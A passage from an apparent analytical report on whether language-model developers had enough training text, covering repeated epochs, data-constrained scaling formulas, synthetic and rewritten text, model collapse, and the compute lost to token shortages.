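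Muennighoff and colleagues tested this advice with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP. A model with 6.3 billion parameters, trained for 9.7 epochs, reached a lower loss than one with 8.7 billion parameters trained for seven. They also applied the formula to Galactica, Meta's 120-billion-parameter model for scientific text. Meta had trained it for 4.25 epochs on 106 billion unique tokens and stopped when the loss rose slightly at the start of the fifth epoch. The researchers saw similar rises in their own runs, but these were temporary. By their formula, Meta would have done better with the same compute by training a 40-billion-parameter model for 12.75 epochs.

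The discount on parameters also helps explain the 0.5% penalty for four epochs. The 8.7-billion-parameter model was nearly four times as large as its 44 billion unique tokens could support. The formula predicts a penalty of about 0.7% for this model, almost three-quarters of it from the excess parameters. Fifteen trillion unique tokens support about 770 billion parameters, so a smaller model's penalty would come only from the repeats.

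### How certain is the ceiling?

The figure of 240 trillion tokens depends on how much of the harm the formula attributes to repeated text and how much to excess parameters. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted several versions to the same 182 runs. In one, only repeated tokens lose value. Another uses the exact sum over the passes instead of the published formula's approximation. The next table applies three of these versions to 15 trillion unique tokens. The second column gives the share of the variation in loss each version explains.

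| Version | Variation explained | 4 epochs (trillions) | 16 epochs (trillions) | Ceiling (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published formula | 78% | 56 | 157 | 240 |
| Only repeated tokens lose value | 74% | 43 | 58 | 59 |
| Exact sum over passes | 81% | 59 | 222 | about 1,440 |

The last version fits best, but only by a little, and the researchers preferred the published one because it is simpler to interpret. All three give similar answers for four epochs, but their ceilings differ by a factor of more than 20. The runs probably can't show which ceiling is right because, in the comparisons at fixed compute, models with less unique text were trained on it more times and were also larger relative to it. "Sixteen epochs" is therefore a rough description of where returns faded in one set of experiments.

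### Good text twice or more text once

Repeating text also lets a developer filter it more strictly. Muennighoff and colleagues ranked the documents in C4 by how well a small model trained on Wikipedia could predict them, and kept the most predictable quarter, 44 billion of 178 billion tokens. A 4.2-billion-parameter model trained on these tokens for almost two passes scored 25.3 on the 19 tasks. Models trained for one pass on 84 billion unfiltered tokens averaged 22.2, although that was nearly twice as much distinct text.

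The benefit did not appear at 2.8 billion parameters, where models trained on filtered and unfiltered text scored almost the same. A different filter, which removed every document that shared a long passage with another, left 21 billion tokens for four passes and lowered the larger model's score to 20.5. Still, the first result shows that a developer may repeat its best sources even when it has other text left, because another pass over them can help a model more than a first pass over weaker text.

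### Why earlier studies found more harm

Two other studies had made repetition look more harmful. In 2022, Danny Hernandez and colleagues found that repeating just 0.1% of the training data 100 times made a model significantly worse, according to Muennighoff and colleagues. In 2023, Xue and colleagues reported that training for many epochs harmed larger models more.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found a way to reconcile these results with the harmless four epochs. They trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters for one to 16 epochs. They also trained models of every size on different amounts of fresh text, so they could measure how much fresh text each repeated run was worth. The extra loss from repeating text, compared with using only fresh text, depended almost entirely on one quantity:

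z = (epochs − 1) × parameters ÷ unique tokens

The extra loss was about 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte, a measure of loss per unit of text that doesn't depend on how a tokenizer divides the text. Repetition therefore raises loss more when there are more extra epochs or less unique text for each parameter.

The earlier experiments had very different values of z. Near the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a four-epoch run has about five unique tokens per parameter, so z is around 0.6 and the extra loss is only about 0.01. Hernandez and colleagues repeated a tiny subset of the text many times, so z was very large for that subset. Xue and colleagues kept the amount of text fixed as they increased model size, so z increased too.

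When Chai and Xiong trained every model on the same 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to about 4 for a 2-billion-parameter one. When they gave every model 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number on web text stayed near 4 for models from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. A larger model therefore tolerates fewer repeats only if its developer doesn't also give it more unique text.

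### When repeats lose half their value

In the same experiments, a second epoch was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. Later epochs lost value sooner than the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues suggests. Chai and Xiong found that repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones, on average, after about this many epochs:

2.7 × (tokens per parameter)^0.24

Token counts here include repeats. The formula gives five or six epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and nearly 11 at 300. Muennighoff's formula reaches the same point only at about 25 epochs.

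Part of this gap comes from differences in method. Muennighoff and colleagues attributed some of the harm to excess parameters, and they left out most runs in which the loss rose. Their formula can never predict that a repeated run will do worse than a single epoch over the same text. In the experiments by Chai and Xiong, about a quarter of the repeated runs that allowed this comparison did worse, nearly all of them at high values of z. However, Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay or dropout, two standard protections against memorising the training text, so repetition may have harmed their models more than it would harm a developer's.

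The kind of text and the order of the repeats also mattered. Models with 59 million parameters improved with four to eight epochs on each of seven sources, but by the sixteenth epoch they had become much worse on code from GitHub, though not on books. Code is more predictable than prose, so a model may have less to learn from another pass. The result for code raises doubts about the common practice of repeating code and mathematics more than web pages. Showing a model each block of text several times in a row raised its loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the same repeats over the run.

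### Getting more from a fixed amount of text

If repeats stop helping because the model starts to memorise its text, better training methods should let it benefit from more repeats. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how good a model could become on 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. With ordinary settings, too many epochs or too many parameters made the loss rise again. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after the researchers chose the best number of epochs for each.

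The first change was to increase weight decay, which pulls the model's parameters towards zero and so discourages memorising. The best setting for the larger models was about 30 times the usual one. With it, loss kept falling as the models grew, up to 140 times the compute-optimal size for that much text. The ordinary recipe would have needed 2.09 times as much text to match the best single model. Extending the trend to a model of unlimited size raises that figure to 2.29.

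Next they trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling. Each model learns slightly different things from the same text. An ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each reduced the text needed by a factor of 3.75. The researchers estimated a factor of 5.17 by extrapolating the trend to an unlimited number of models of unlimited size. The ordinary recipe already repeated its text, so these savings are in addition to those from repetition.

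Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but a smaller model can retain most of the benefit. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight models, each with 300 million parameters, then trained one new model of that size on the generated and original text together. The new model retained 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

The larger savings require enormous compute. By the usual rule, training the best single model took about 1,100 times as much compute as one compute-optimal pass through the same text, and training the best ensemble took roughly ten times as much as that. A compute-optimal pass through 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, so using even the single-model recipe at that scale would take more than 100 times the compute of the largest run estimated for the period. A developer with a few times the compute-optimal amount could expect only part of the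 benefit.

The methods may be more useful for scarce kinds of text. Kim and colleagues gave an existing 3-billion-parameter Llama model further training on 4 billion tokens of mathematics. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on 73 billion tokens. They describe this as a 17.5-fold saving in data, but the comparison favors the ensemble because they also changed its batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates. This change alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, and they did not make it for the model trained on 73 billion tokens.

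Later work tries to predict the best settings in advance. Lovelace and colleagues (2026) add a penalty for memorising to the Chinchilla formula. With 100 million unique tokens, the recipe based on their formula reaches its lowest loss, 3.35, at about 10^19 FLOP, and more compute makes the model worse. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) keeps the basic approach but adjusts the settings to the size of the run. For example, doubling the number of epochs called for about 1.6 times as much weight decay. These adjustments lowered the loss to 3.27 with the same compute. With ensembling and ten times the compute, the loss fell below 3.20, and it kept falling with more compute.

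So the number of useful epochs depends partly on the training method. Most of this work appeared too late to help with the runs of 2023 and 2024, although large developers could have found similar methods without publishing them.

### Do the results hold for much larger runs?

The largest models in the main study by Muennighoff and colleagues used 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP, about 1/4,000 of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. The four-epoch result came from 44 billion unique tokens, and a 15-trillion-token dataset would be about 340 times larger. The from-scratch experiments with stronger weight decay or ensembling were smaller still, with at most 1.6 billion unique tokens.

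There are good reasons to expect the main result to carry over to larger models. Four epochs did almost no harm to models with 2.8, 4.2 or 8.7 billion parameters, and the harm showed no sign of growing over that range. If the results of Chai and Xiong hold at larger scales, the harm depends on the amount of unique text per parameter, and large runs had plenty. A dense model with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion unique tokens would have 37 unique tokens per parameter, compared with about five in a four-epoch run at the Chinchilla ratio. For four epochs, z would be 0.08 and the extra loss about 0.0014 bits per byte, too small for Chai and Xiong to have measured reliably in their own models. Developers also repeat text in practice. Hugging Face made about two passes through trillions of tokens for SmolLM2, though it had no equally large fresh dataset for comparison.

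But the formulas have not predicted larger runs very accurately. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) refitted the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues to the lower-compute runs from that study and used it to predict the tenth that used the most compute. The typical error was about 8%, many times the 0.5% increase in loss from training for four epochs. The original Chinchilla formula, which treats repeats as fresh text, had an error of about 9%. Bryant and Liu did better with a formula in which memorising depends on the model's size and the amount of unique text, but they tested it on the same small runs.

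Larger models might also learn more from their first pass over a text, leaving less to learn from the second, whereas the formula assumes that models of any size learn the same share. It is also unclear whether the formula applies to mixture-of-experts models, since Muennighoff's models were all dense. If the inactive experts can also memorise text, z should count all parameters. For a model that uses one-eighth of its weights at a time, that would make z eight times as high.

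Real training sets are also less uniform than C4, and many already contain repeats. FineWeb has 15 trillion tokens but only about 4 trillion distinct ones, so four epochs over it would mean about 15 passes over the average page. By Muennighoff's formula, this would be worth about 40 trillion fresh tokens, compared with 56 trillion if all 15 trillion were unique. These estimates use the average amount of repetition, but some pages appear in FineWeb once and others dozens of times.

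These doubts matter much less for two to four epochs than for 16. If repeated text lost its value five times as fast in a large model, with R* at 3 instead of 15, a second pass through good text would still be worth 85% as much as fresh text. At 16 epochs, the same change would reduce the value of 15 trillion unique tokens from the equivalent of 157 trillion fresh tokens to about 60 trillion. A developer could reasonably have planned a large run around a few passes through its text, but would have needed to run its own large experiments before relying on many more.

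## What did synthetic and rewritten text add?

By the end of 2025, developers had used language models to write or rewrite trillions of tokens of training text. In experiments with small models, mixing this text with web pages worked better than using web pages alone, and rewriting a good source worked better than repeating it ten times. But some developers relied on synthetic text in runs far too small to exhaust the web, so its growing use is weak evidence of a shortage.

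### Three ways to produce text

Microsoft's Phi models are the best-known example of training on newly generated text. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) describes about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like text generated for one of them, phi-1.5, on subjects such as science and daily life. The researchers started from 20,000 topics to make the text more varied. The whole training set was synthetic except for 6 billion tokens of filtered code. The facts in such text come from the model that generates it, so developers usually use a powerful one.

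Rewriting an existing page is easier than writing a new one because the facts are already there. In 2024, Pratyush Maini and colleagues introduced WRAP, in which a model rewrites web pages in another style, such as that of Wikipedia or questions and answers. Su and colleagues adopted the idea for Nemotron-CC. They note that models with 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters had been good enough for rewriting.

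In mathematics and programming, developers can also generate problems with solutions and check the results. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes how Microsoft did this for a 14-billion-parameter model. A model answered each question several times. Microsoft dropped a question as too easy if all the answers agreed, and as too hard or unclear if they were entirely inconsistent. For the rest, it treated the most common answer as correct. To make programming exercises, a model wrote instructions for producing existing code. Microsoft kept an exercise only if a model could closely reproduce the code from the instruction. It also ran synthetic code against tests. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) presents a related method that turns ordinary pretraining documents into training data for mathematical reasoning.

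All of these methods still need human text. Abdin and colleagues found that small errors in a source could badly damage the text derived from it, and that human-written questions were much more useful than synthetic ones.

### How Nvidia rewrote web pages

Nvidia sorted its Common Crawl pages by quality. It chose about 403 billion tokens from the worst pages and 451 billion from the best, and skipped the middle-quality pages for lack of time and resources. It then cut each page into segments of at most about 500 to 2,000 tokens, depending on the task, because the model tended to leave out details when given a long passage.

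Nvidia used Mistral NeMo, an open model with 12 billion parameters, to rewrite the segments. The model rewrote the worst pages in the style of Wikipedia, which removed errors and clutter. Nvidia put the best pages through five prompts, one each for a Wikipedia-style version, questions and answers, a condensed passage, only the useful knowledge, and an organised list of key facts. It then removed unfinished outputs, stock phrases such as "Here is a paraphrased version", and anything shorter than 50 tokens.

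Rewriting produced 336 billion tokens from the worst pages and about 1.5 trillion from the best, 3.4 times as many as the best pages originally contained. Su and colleagues did not check whether the rewritten text was faithful to the originals, and they suggest that errors introduced in rewriting may explain why some test scores fell.

This took little compute by the standards of a large run. A model with 12 billion parameters uses about 24 billion FLOP per token, so reading the sources and writing the new text took roughly 10^23 FLOP, or 0.3% of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Even if the chips generated text at 1% of their peak speed, as Sardana and colleagues assume, the job would have taken about 6% as much chip time as training Llama 3.1 405B.

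### How much synthetic text did developers use?

Abdin and colleagues give an unusually full breakdown for Phi-4, which processed about 10 trillion tokens in pretraining.

| Source | Share of training | Distinct tokens (billions) | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly generated text and problems | 40% | 290 | 13.8 |
| Rewritten web pages | 15% | 290 | 5.2 |
| Code, partly synthetic | 20% | 820 | 2.4 |
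| Filtered web pages | 15% | 1,300 | 1.2 |
| Papers, books and other acquired text | 10% | 580 | 1.7 |

At least 55% of Phi-4's training was therefore on synthetic text, but this came from only 580 billion distinct tokens, which Microsoft repeated many times. (Elsewhere, Abdin and colleagues put their synthetic datasets at about 400 billion tokens, without explaining the difference.)

Nvidia made a much larger amount of distinct synthetic text. Nemotron-CC contains 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens, and Nvidia later added 2.1 trillion for Nemotron 3 Nano. The total of 4 trillion is nearly as much as the 4.4 trillion tokens of human text in Nemotron-CC.

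Other developers disclosed less. Alibaba used its earlier models to generate trillions of the tokens for Qwen3, according to the Qwen3 technical report, but did not give an exact share. Moonshot AI rewrote factual and mathematical sources for Kimi K2 but did not give a total for the rewritten text.

### Rewriting compared with repeating

In its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI compared rewriting text with repeating it. The company trained an early version of Kimi K2 on wiki text in three ways and measured its accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

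| Training text | Epochs | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten rewritten versions | 1 | 28.94% |

Training on ten rewritten versions beat ten passes through the original by 5.2 percentage points. About 70% of this gain came from making ten passes through a single rewritten version, and using ten different versions added only 1.6 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the form of the rewritten text rather than from avoiding repeats. This was a small experiment on one kind of knowledge, and Moonshot did not compare rewriting with an equal amount of new human text.

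Unlike Nvidia, Moonshot checked that each rewritten passage kept the meaning of its source. It also rewrote long documents piece by piece, giving the model the earlier pieces as context to keep the whole document coherent.

Su and colleagues found a smaller benefit. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. The first was trained on eight passes through the best web pages. For the second, they replaced four of those passes with rewritten text. This raised the average score on ten tests from 55.8 to 56.7 but hardly changed the MMLU score. A large gain was unlikely because the fifth to eighth passes are still worth about 72% as much as fresh text, according to the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues.

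Rewriting the worst pages helped somewhat more, raising the average from 52.5 to 54.0, although MMLU fell from 48.2 to 47.1. The aim there was to clean up poor text, which would be useful to a developer regardless of how much text they had.

### Rewriting compared with more web text

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger comparison at Meta. The team trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. The synthetic text consisted of web pages rewritten in clear prose, web pages rewritten as questions and answers, and new textbooks. In the main experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote all of it.

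Rewritten text alone was no better than web text, and synthetic textbooks alone were clearly worse. But in longer runs, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than those trained on web text alone.

The team then tried more mixing ratios. For clear prose, the best share was about 30% at every scale tested. For questions and answers, it fell from around 50% in small runs to 30% in larger ones. Textbooks worked best at less than 5% in small runs and at somewhat higher shares in larger ones. The 30% figure is approximate because the team tested shares of 20% and 50% in this search, but none in between.

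The speed-up of 5 to 10 times probably overstates what a leading developer would gain. Kang and colleagues used unfiltered web text, so some of the benefit must come from cleaning that a good filter would also do. Their fitted trends also suggest that larger models tolerate less synthetic text. Using a better model to write the synthetic text may not help. In a separate test with Llama 3 models, text from an 8-billion-parameter model was better than text from a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter model gave no further improvement.

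Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained over 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters on 23 datasets, which they call QualityPajama. Nine of the datasets contained synthetic text, and models trained on those had at most 3 billion parameters. They again found that mixtures beat either kind of text alone, and that the best ratio changed with compute. The two papers share most of their authors and methods, so this is not independent confirmation. In both, models were trained on each text only once, so neither paper compares rewriting with training for more epochs.

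Extrapolated roughly to a model of Llama 3.1 405B's size and training length, the second paper's fitted formulas predict a loss of 1.66 when questions and answers make up one-third of the training text, and 1.80 with web text alone. They also predict 1.71 for questions and answers alone, well below web text, although Kang and colleagues had found no significant advantage over web text. The extrapolation covers at least a 10,000-fold increase in compute, so even the size of the gain from mixing is very uncertain.

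Microsoft compared repeated synthetic text with fresh web text. In the later part of training, some models made four passes through a fixed set of synthetic text and others made 12. Fresh web pages filled the remaining tokens, so every model of a given size trained on the same number of tokens. The models with 12 passes scored higher on MMLU, even though they had seen less distinct text.

Synthetic text was much less useful for learning facts. Microsoft trained a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic text alone and compared it with its predecessor, phi-3-medium, which was also trained on web pages. The new model scored 12.1 points higher on a programming test but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. When rewritten web pages made up half of the training text, the gap on TriviaQA shrank to 7.7 points. Microsoft therefore kept some web text in Phi-4, although a mixture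 with more synthetic text had scored slightly better on average in shorter runs.

### How much larger could a run be?

The mixing ratio roughly limits how much synthetic text can add to a stock of human text. If rewritten text makes up 30% of the mixture, the total number of tokens is about 43% larger than with the human text alone. In compute-optimal training, the number of tokens grows with the square root of compute, so the larger mixture would support a run with about twice as much compute, provided that rewritten tokens are as useful as fresh ones.

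A developer short of web text could use more than 30% rewritten text. In Kang and colleagues' experiments with 1-billion-parameter models, two-thirds rewritten text worked about as well as one-third. A two-thirds share would triple the number of tokens and support a run nine times as large. No published experiment shows whether rewritten tokens remain as useful at this share in a frontier model, and the weaker results for larger models give reason to doubt it.

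### Model collapse

In 2023, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse, a decline in quality when models train on text generated by earlier models. Each generation reproduces common patterns well but misses some of the rare ones, so the next generation cannot learn them.

Suppose a word appears once in a text of a million words, and a model writes a new text of the same length by choosing words at random, at the rates they appeared in the original. There is a 37% chance that the new text will not contain the word. If it doesn't, a model trained only on the new text will never produce the word. If each later model trains only on the text written by the one before it, the chance that the word has disappeared after five generations is about 73%.

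The usual reply is that developers add synthetic text to human text instead of replacing it. In the example, every training set would then include the original text, so no model would lose the word completely. Rewriting pipelines like Nvidia's start from human pages each time, which makes it harder for errors to build up over generations. Developers can also test synthetic code or check mathematical answers, and throw out what fails.

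Findings differ on how much synthetic text can safely be used in training. Kang and colleagues cite work by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), who found signs of model collapse in a small model when as little as 1% of its training text was synthetic. Kang and colleagues saw no such harm from mixing rewritten pages with web text. When they used synthetic textbooks instead, a mixture with one-third textbooks overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, but one with two-thirds remained worse. They consider this consistent with model collapse, though they trained only one generation of models and could not observe a decline over several.

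Model collapse is a reason to limit the share of synthetic text in the runs of 2023–2025, but it does not show that the text was useless. Phi-4 performed well with synthetic text as more than half of its training data.

### Was synthetic text a response to scarcity?

A developer that uses synthetic text because it has run out of human text would already have used all the human text it considers good enough and repeated the best of it a few times. A developer that only wants better text for the same compute would use synthetic text even in short runs and leave ordinary web pages unused.

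Microsoft seems to have used synthetic text in Phi-4 to improve quality rather than to make up for a shortage. The run took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, 1/45 of the compute for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had already trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens. If Microsoft had been short of web text, it would have repeated its 1.3 trillion tokens of filtered web text more, but it made only 1.2 passes through them, compared with almost 14 through its newly generated text.

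Microsoft also gave quality as its reason for using synthetic text. Abdin and colleagues write that it was not "a cheap substitute for organic data" (human-written text). One advantage is that it can present reasoning in an order a model can follow. A person may put the answer to a mathematics problem before the working, so the model has to predict the answer before the steps that lead to it. Synthetic text is also closer in style to what the finished model will write for its users.

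Su and colleagues at Nvidia used synthetic text both to get more training data and to improve its quality. They wanted a dataset large enough for runs of 15 trillion tokens, and they rewrote their best pages partly to avoid repeating them too often. They also built a smaller dataset of 1.1 trillion tokens, nearly half of it synthetic questions and answers. It did better than DCLM-Baseline in a run of a trillion tokens, which is short enough that text was not scarce. Better filtering may explain part of the improvement, since Nvidia also changed its classifiers.

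Moonshot AI said it rewrote training text because human data was scarce. Its announcement of Kimi K2 repeats OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's description of human data as a finite "fossil fuel" and adds that the supply is growing far more slowly than compute. Six months earlier, *Kimi k1.5* (2025) had made a similar point about pretraining to explain why the company was expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. Ten rewritten versions had worked best in Moonshot's test, but it rewrote each large collection of factual text at most twice. It mainly rewrote factual and mathematical text, which suggests it was short of particular kinds of good text more than of text in general.

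The most useful experiment would use large training runs to compare rewritten text with an equal amount of new human text that had passed the same filters. If the rewritten text produced better models, developers would have reason to use it however much human text they had. It would mainly be useful as a substitute when new text was scarce if it outperformed only repeated text. Kang and colleagues came closest to this experiment. Their mixtures outperformed new web text, but that text was unfiltered and the models were small.

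## Was there enough text for the largest runs of the period?

There was enough text for dense models. A developer with 15 trillion distinct tokens, about what Meta used for Llama 3, could have trained a dense model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP by going through its text three times. By the standard formulas, this would have wasted about 4% of the compute. A mixture-of-experts run of that size would have been somewhat short of text, and text was clearly scarce for a developer that also wanted to overtrain a very large model.

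### How large a run could the text support?

The rule D = √(C·r/6) also gives the largest compute-optimal run for a given number of tokens:

C = 6D²/r

Because D is squared, twice the text supports a run four times as large. The table applies this to datasets the size of Llama 3's from 2024 and Qwen3's from 2025. Run sizes are in units of 10^25 FLOP, so Llama 3.1 405B is 3.8 and the higher estimate for GPT-4.5 is 30. The discounted rows use the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, which counts repeated tokens for less than fresh ones, so four passes through 15 trillion tokens count as 56 trillion fresh tokens.

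| Text | r = 20 | r = 40 | r = 120 | r = 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion, one pass | 6.8 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 0.56 |
| 15 trillion, four passes, repeats as good as fresh | 110 | 54 | 18 | 9.0 |
| 15 trillion, four passes, discounted | 93 | 47 | 16 | 7.8 |
| 36 trillion, one pass | 39 | 19 | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| 36 trillion, four passes, repeats as good as fresh | 620 | 310 | 100 | 52 |
| 36 trillion, four passes, discounted | 540 | 270 | 90 | 45 |

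A run of 10^26 FLOP needs more than one pass through 15 trillion tokens at any of these ratios. Four passes are enough at 20, 40 and 120 tokens per parameter, even after the discount, but fall slightly short at 240. For 3 × 10^26 FLOP, four passes are enough at 20 and 40 but not at 120 or 240.

The larger dataset probably came too late for the largest runs. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 came out in February 2025, two months before Alibaba disclosed its 36 trillion tokens and Meta disclosed about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. Alibaba must have had its text for some time by then, and OpenAI and xAI may have had just as much. But the highest counts that anyone had disclosed for a large open model in 2024 were 15 to 18 trillion, so 15 trillion is the safer assumption for runs that started that year. (Eighteen trillion would support runs 44% larger.)

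The web held much more text than developers had collected. The most demanding run considered here, 3 × 10^26 FLOP at 240 tokens per parameter, needs about 110 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates the effective stock of text, which allows for training on the same text more than once, at 300 trillion tokens, with a lower bound of 100 trillion. Any shortage at these sizes was therefore mostly a shortage of collected and filtered text, which developers could reduce with time and money.

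### What does a shortage of tokens cost?

A developer with too few tokens can still use all of its compute by training a larger model. To estimate how much higher the loss would be than with enough tokens, we need the Chinchilla formula, which predicts loss from model size and the number of training tokens. The other two methods of Hoffmann and colleagues only find the best split of compute between model size and tokens, as Besiroglu and colleagues point out.

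The reducible loss is the part above E, which more compute can remove. With the corrected constants, 51% of it comes from the model's limited size at the best split and 49% from limited data. Halving the tokens and doubling the parameters multiplies the size term by 2^−0.348, or 0.786, and the data term by 2^0.366, or 1.289:

0.513 × 0.786 + 0.487 × 1.289 ≈ 1.031

So the reducible loss rises by 3.1%, which is only about 0.1% of the total loss at 10^26 FLOP. But reducible loss falls slowly with compute, as C^−0.178 at the best split, so this increase is equivalent to losing 16% of the compute.

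By the same calculation, a run loses 6% of its compute with two-thirds of the optimal tokens, 34% with one-third, and about 50% with one-quarter. These percentages are the same for a run of any size. They change little with the fitting error in the original Chinchilla paper, whose constants give a loss of 14% with half the optimal tokens and 43% with one-quarter.

The estimates for severe shortages are less reliable. A developer that starts at 20 tokens per parameter, then quarters its tokens and quadruples its parameters, ends up with 1.25 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter from their fit because the losses in those runs were much higher than the formula predicted. Muennighoff and colleagues found that excess parameters lose value faster than repeated text, which is a reason to repeat text before enlarging the model.

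Adding parameters without adding text also has a limit. Epoch AI calls this strategy undertraining and estimates that it can deliver the equivalent of up to two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling. The corrected constants lower that to a factor of about 56. At 120 tokens per parameter, a single pass through 15 trillion tokens supports a compute-optimal run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the most that undertraining could achieve would be equivalent to a compute-optimal run of about 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

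A run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP without repeats is well short of that ceiling, since even at the best split that much compute would reach only half of it. The limit is soft because more compute would still have produced a better model, but the returns would have been poor. Tripling compute from 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP on one pass would have been worth only a 1.8-fold increase at the best split.

### How much compute would the largest runs have lost?

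The next table gives the share of compute that a developer with 15 trillion distinct tokens loses. In the rows with repeats, the developer makes as many passes over the tokens as the run needs, up to four, and puts any remaining compute into a larger model. The calculation assumes that the Chinchilla exponents also hold for mixture-of-experts models.

| Run size (FLOP) | Passes | r = 20 | r = 40 | r = 120 | r = 240 |
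|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 × 10^25 | One | None | Under 1% | 12% | 28% |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | Up to four | None | Under 1% | 1% | 3% |
| 10^26 | One | 1% | 10% | 34% | 51% |
| 10^26 | Up to four | Under 1% | 1% | 4% | 7% |
| 3 × 10^26 | One | 18% | 34% | 60% | 73% |
| 3 × 10^26 | Up to four | 2% | 4% | 10% | 20% |

With repeats, the loss is above 5% in only three cases: a run of 10^26 FLOP at 240 tokens per parameter, and runs of 3 × 10^26 FLOP at 120 and 240. A developer could make up for a 4% loss by extending a hundred-day run by about four days, so it seems unlikely that one would have chosen a much smaller run to avoid it. A loss of 20% could matter more, especially if other teams wanted the same chips.

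In most of these cases, a developer would not have had enough text without repeating some of it. But a dense model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP needed no repeats, so Meta could train Llama 3.1 405B in one pass with close to the best split of compute between model size and training tokens.

### What if repeats are worth less?

These results depend on repeated text keeping most of its value in large runs. Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on the same 1 billion unique tokens. Over four epochs, repeated tokens were worth 81% as much as fresh ones in a model with 59 million parameters, but 59% as much in a model with 1 billion parameters. The smaller model had 17 unique tokens per parameter, and the larger had one.

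At 3 × 10^26 FLOP and 120 tokens per parameter, four passes through 15 trillion tokens would give about 18 unique tokens per active parameter. The 81% figure is therefore the closer match, and using it raises the estimated loss of compute from 10% to 18%. If the inactive experts also memorise text, the relevant ratio is only about two unique tokens per parameter, and the loss would be closer to a third.

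The result for 10^26 FLOP is less sensitive to this, because most of the benefit comes from the second pass. The lowest value that Chai and Xiong measured for a second pass was 87% of the value of fresh text. At that value, two passes would reduce the loss at 120 tokens per parameter from 34% to 13%.

Their fitted formula also predicts a point beyond which more compute stops helping. With 1 billion unique tokens, the predicted loss is lowest for a model with 297 million parameters trained for 5.6 epochs. Beyond that, either a larger model or more epochs would raise the loss. Reaching this point takes about 10^19 FLOP, roughly 42 times the compute of the best single-pass run on the same text.

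If the same multiple held for 15 trillion tokens, the largest useful run would be about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP for a dense model at 40 tokens per parameter. For a sparse model, it would be about 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP at 120 tokens per parameter and 2.4 × 10^26 at 240, and the 240 figure is below the largest runs of the period. These would be hard limits, but they are extrapolated from a dataset 15,000 times smaller, and Chai and Xiong trained without the usual protections against memorising.

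### What if much of the text is weak or duplicated?

Developers value some tokens more than others, although the formulas treat them all alike. Suppose only half of a 15-trillion-token dataset is good enough to repeat. A developer could train on the better half four times and the rest once, processing 37.5 trillion tokens in total. By Muennighoff's formula, these are worth about 35 trillion fresh tokens. For a run that needs 45 trillion, such as 10^26 FLOP at 120 tokens per parameter or 3 × 10^26 at 40, the loss of compute would rise from 4% to 7%.

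Hidden duplicates would matter more. Public collections of English web text have only 4 to 5 trillion distinct tokens each, and four passes through 5 trillion are worth fewer than 19 trillion fresh ones. A run of 10^26 FLOP would then lose 10% of its compute at 40 tokens per parameter and 28% at 120, while a run of 3 × 10^26 at 120 would lose about half. (More than four passes would reduce the larger losses somewhat.)

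A developer that relied on English web pages from Common Crawl would therefore not have had enough text to train a sparse model at 10^26 FLOP. The companies behind the largest runs had other sources, such as code and text in other languages.

### How much do the results for sparse models depend on the ratio?

The table shows the clearest shortages at 240 tokens per active parameter, the least certain of the four ratios. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) again finds, at each of five compute budgets, that sparser models should have fewer active parameters, but the size of the effect at 10^26 FLOP is much less clear.

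*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* finds that a model that uses one of 32 experts needs about 6.5 times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model at 10^20 FLOP. The multiple falls to 4.0 at 10^21 and 2.4 at 10^22. If it continued to fall, a sparse model trained with 10^26 FLOP would need hardly more text than a dense one, and repeating text would easily cover the difference. But the paper's best ratio for dense models is only about 5 tokens per parameter, far below other estimates, so its results may not transfer well. Abnar and colleagues also saw no sign that sparsity's effect on the loss weakens as compute grows, though this doesn't directly measure how many tokens a sparse model needs.

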